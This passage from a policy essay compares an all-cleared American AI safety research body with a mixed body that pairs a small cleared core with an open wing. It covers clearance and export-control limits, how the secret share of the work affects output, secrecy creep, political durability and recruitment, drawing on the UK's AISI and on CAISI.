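| Tests that use secret weapons data | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Sabotage tests on an unreleased commercial model | 20 | 10 | 30, or fewer if export controls apply |
| Alignment theory and free software | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Publishing without a security review | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The last row reflects American clearance rules, which generally require people who have had access to secrets to submit related writing for government review before they publish it, even after they leave. A cleared researcher can still write papers about debate, but may have to wait for permission to publish them.

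Export controls could reduce the open wing's access to unreleased models. Under the normal exception for permanent residents, 20 of the 30 people could keep access and the ten with temporary visas would lose it. If the government excluded every foreign national, only 14 could keep access. The other 16 could still work on theory, released models and software.

Which body gets more done depends on how much of the work is secret. The all-cleared body can do 20 person-years of work a year, whatever the mix. The mixed body can do 40 if no more than a quarter of the work is secret, because its ten cleared people can then cover all the secret work. Above a quarter, the number of cleared people limits the total. When half the work is secret, the mixed body can do only 20 person-years, the same as the all-cleared body, and above half it does less.

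This assumes the two groups cooperate perfectly, which they won't. The cleared staff would have to spend time turning secret concerns into questions the open wing could study, and checking that its papers did not accidentally reveal anything secret. If this took a fifth of their time, the ten would do the work of eight, and the break-even point would fall from 50 per cent to 40 per cent. The calculation also treats researchers as interchangeable. If the only expert on a certain kind of model is in the open wing, the cleared core may be much weaker than you would expect from its size.

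Judging by the projects AISI has published, the secret share of alignment research is probably well below 40 per cent. But an organisation that mainly tested whether models could help build weapons would have good reason to get security clearance for all its staff. In the United States, some nuclear information counts as secret as soon as anyone produces it, so the open wing should not test whether a model can design a nuclear bomb.

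The mixed body would also start work sooner. If a Top Secret clearance takes nine months, an all-cleared body with no interim clearances would lose 15 person-years while its 20 recruits waited. In the mixed body, the ten core members could do open research while they waited. The fees hardly matter, since a first Top Secret clearance costs the agency a little over $5,000.

Staff on loan from non-profits could connect the two groups. A citizen who studied deception at a charity could join the cleared core for two years, then return to the open wing with a better sense of which problems mattered, though unable to explain exactly why. The 16 non-citizens could not do this, except perhaps one or two with a skill rare enough to justify limited access to a single project.

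### Objections to a mixed American body

Secrecy might gradually spread to the open wing. Cleared staff can work on anything, so managers may come to prefer them, and ambitious researchers may then apply for clearance to get the most interesting projects. Each finding that might help an enemy gives officials another reason to restrict the next one. Eventually the open wing might end up publishing only work that nobody in the cleared core cares about.

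The British record is fairly encouraging. AISI kept publishing alignment research after ministers added "Security" to its name, and its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* advertises the chance to publish as a benefit of working there. AISI has kept much of its chemistry and biology work secret, but so far it seems not to have restricted most of its alignment research.

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had published as a standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. An open alignment wing that shared managers with an intelligence agency would face similar suspicion, even if its work was sound. The best protection is probably to give the open wing a separate employer and a written right to publish, and to let outsiders rerun its experiments.

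A new president could also close the body or redirect it to making military systems more obedient. Trump's 2026 memorandum cancelled Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, and CAISI has changed its name twice in about 16 months.

AISI has been more stable, lasting under three prime ministers from two parties without any basis in law. This suggests that political support has mattered more than legal status. That support may be hard to reproduce in Washington, although members of both parties have introduced bills to give CAISI a legal basis. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a five-year authorisation, with a review by the congressional auditor after three years. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a president could still neglect it.

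Having several sponsors would also help. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, and the group survived because the agency in charge of nuclear weapons took over as sponsor. An open wing funded by an energy laboratory, the National Science Foundation and private charities could similarly outlast a hostile commerce secretary. It would spend more time writing reports for its funders, but this seems worthwhile.

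Finally, the best researchers might refuse to join. Some would object to the pay or to questions about drug use, and others to working near weapons programmes. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company decided not to renew it. A researcher who reads Trump's memorandum could reasonably suspect that "steerability" will be used to make autonomous weapons follow orders.

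AISI shows that low pay need not prevent recruitment. According to The New York Times, many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". AISI also recruited while announcing closer ties with Dstl. But its researchers were joining a civilian body, and many posts did not require clearance.

An American body could offer similar terms to staff in its open wing. They would have a civilian employer, no obligation to seek clearance, and a contract that let them decline military projects. The cleared core would still be hard to staff, but in the hypothetical team it needs only ten people.
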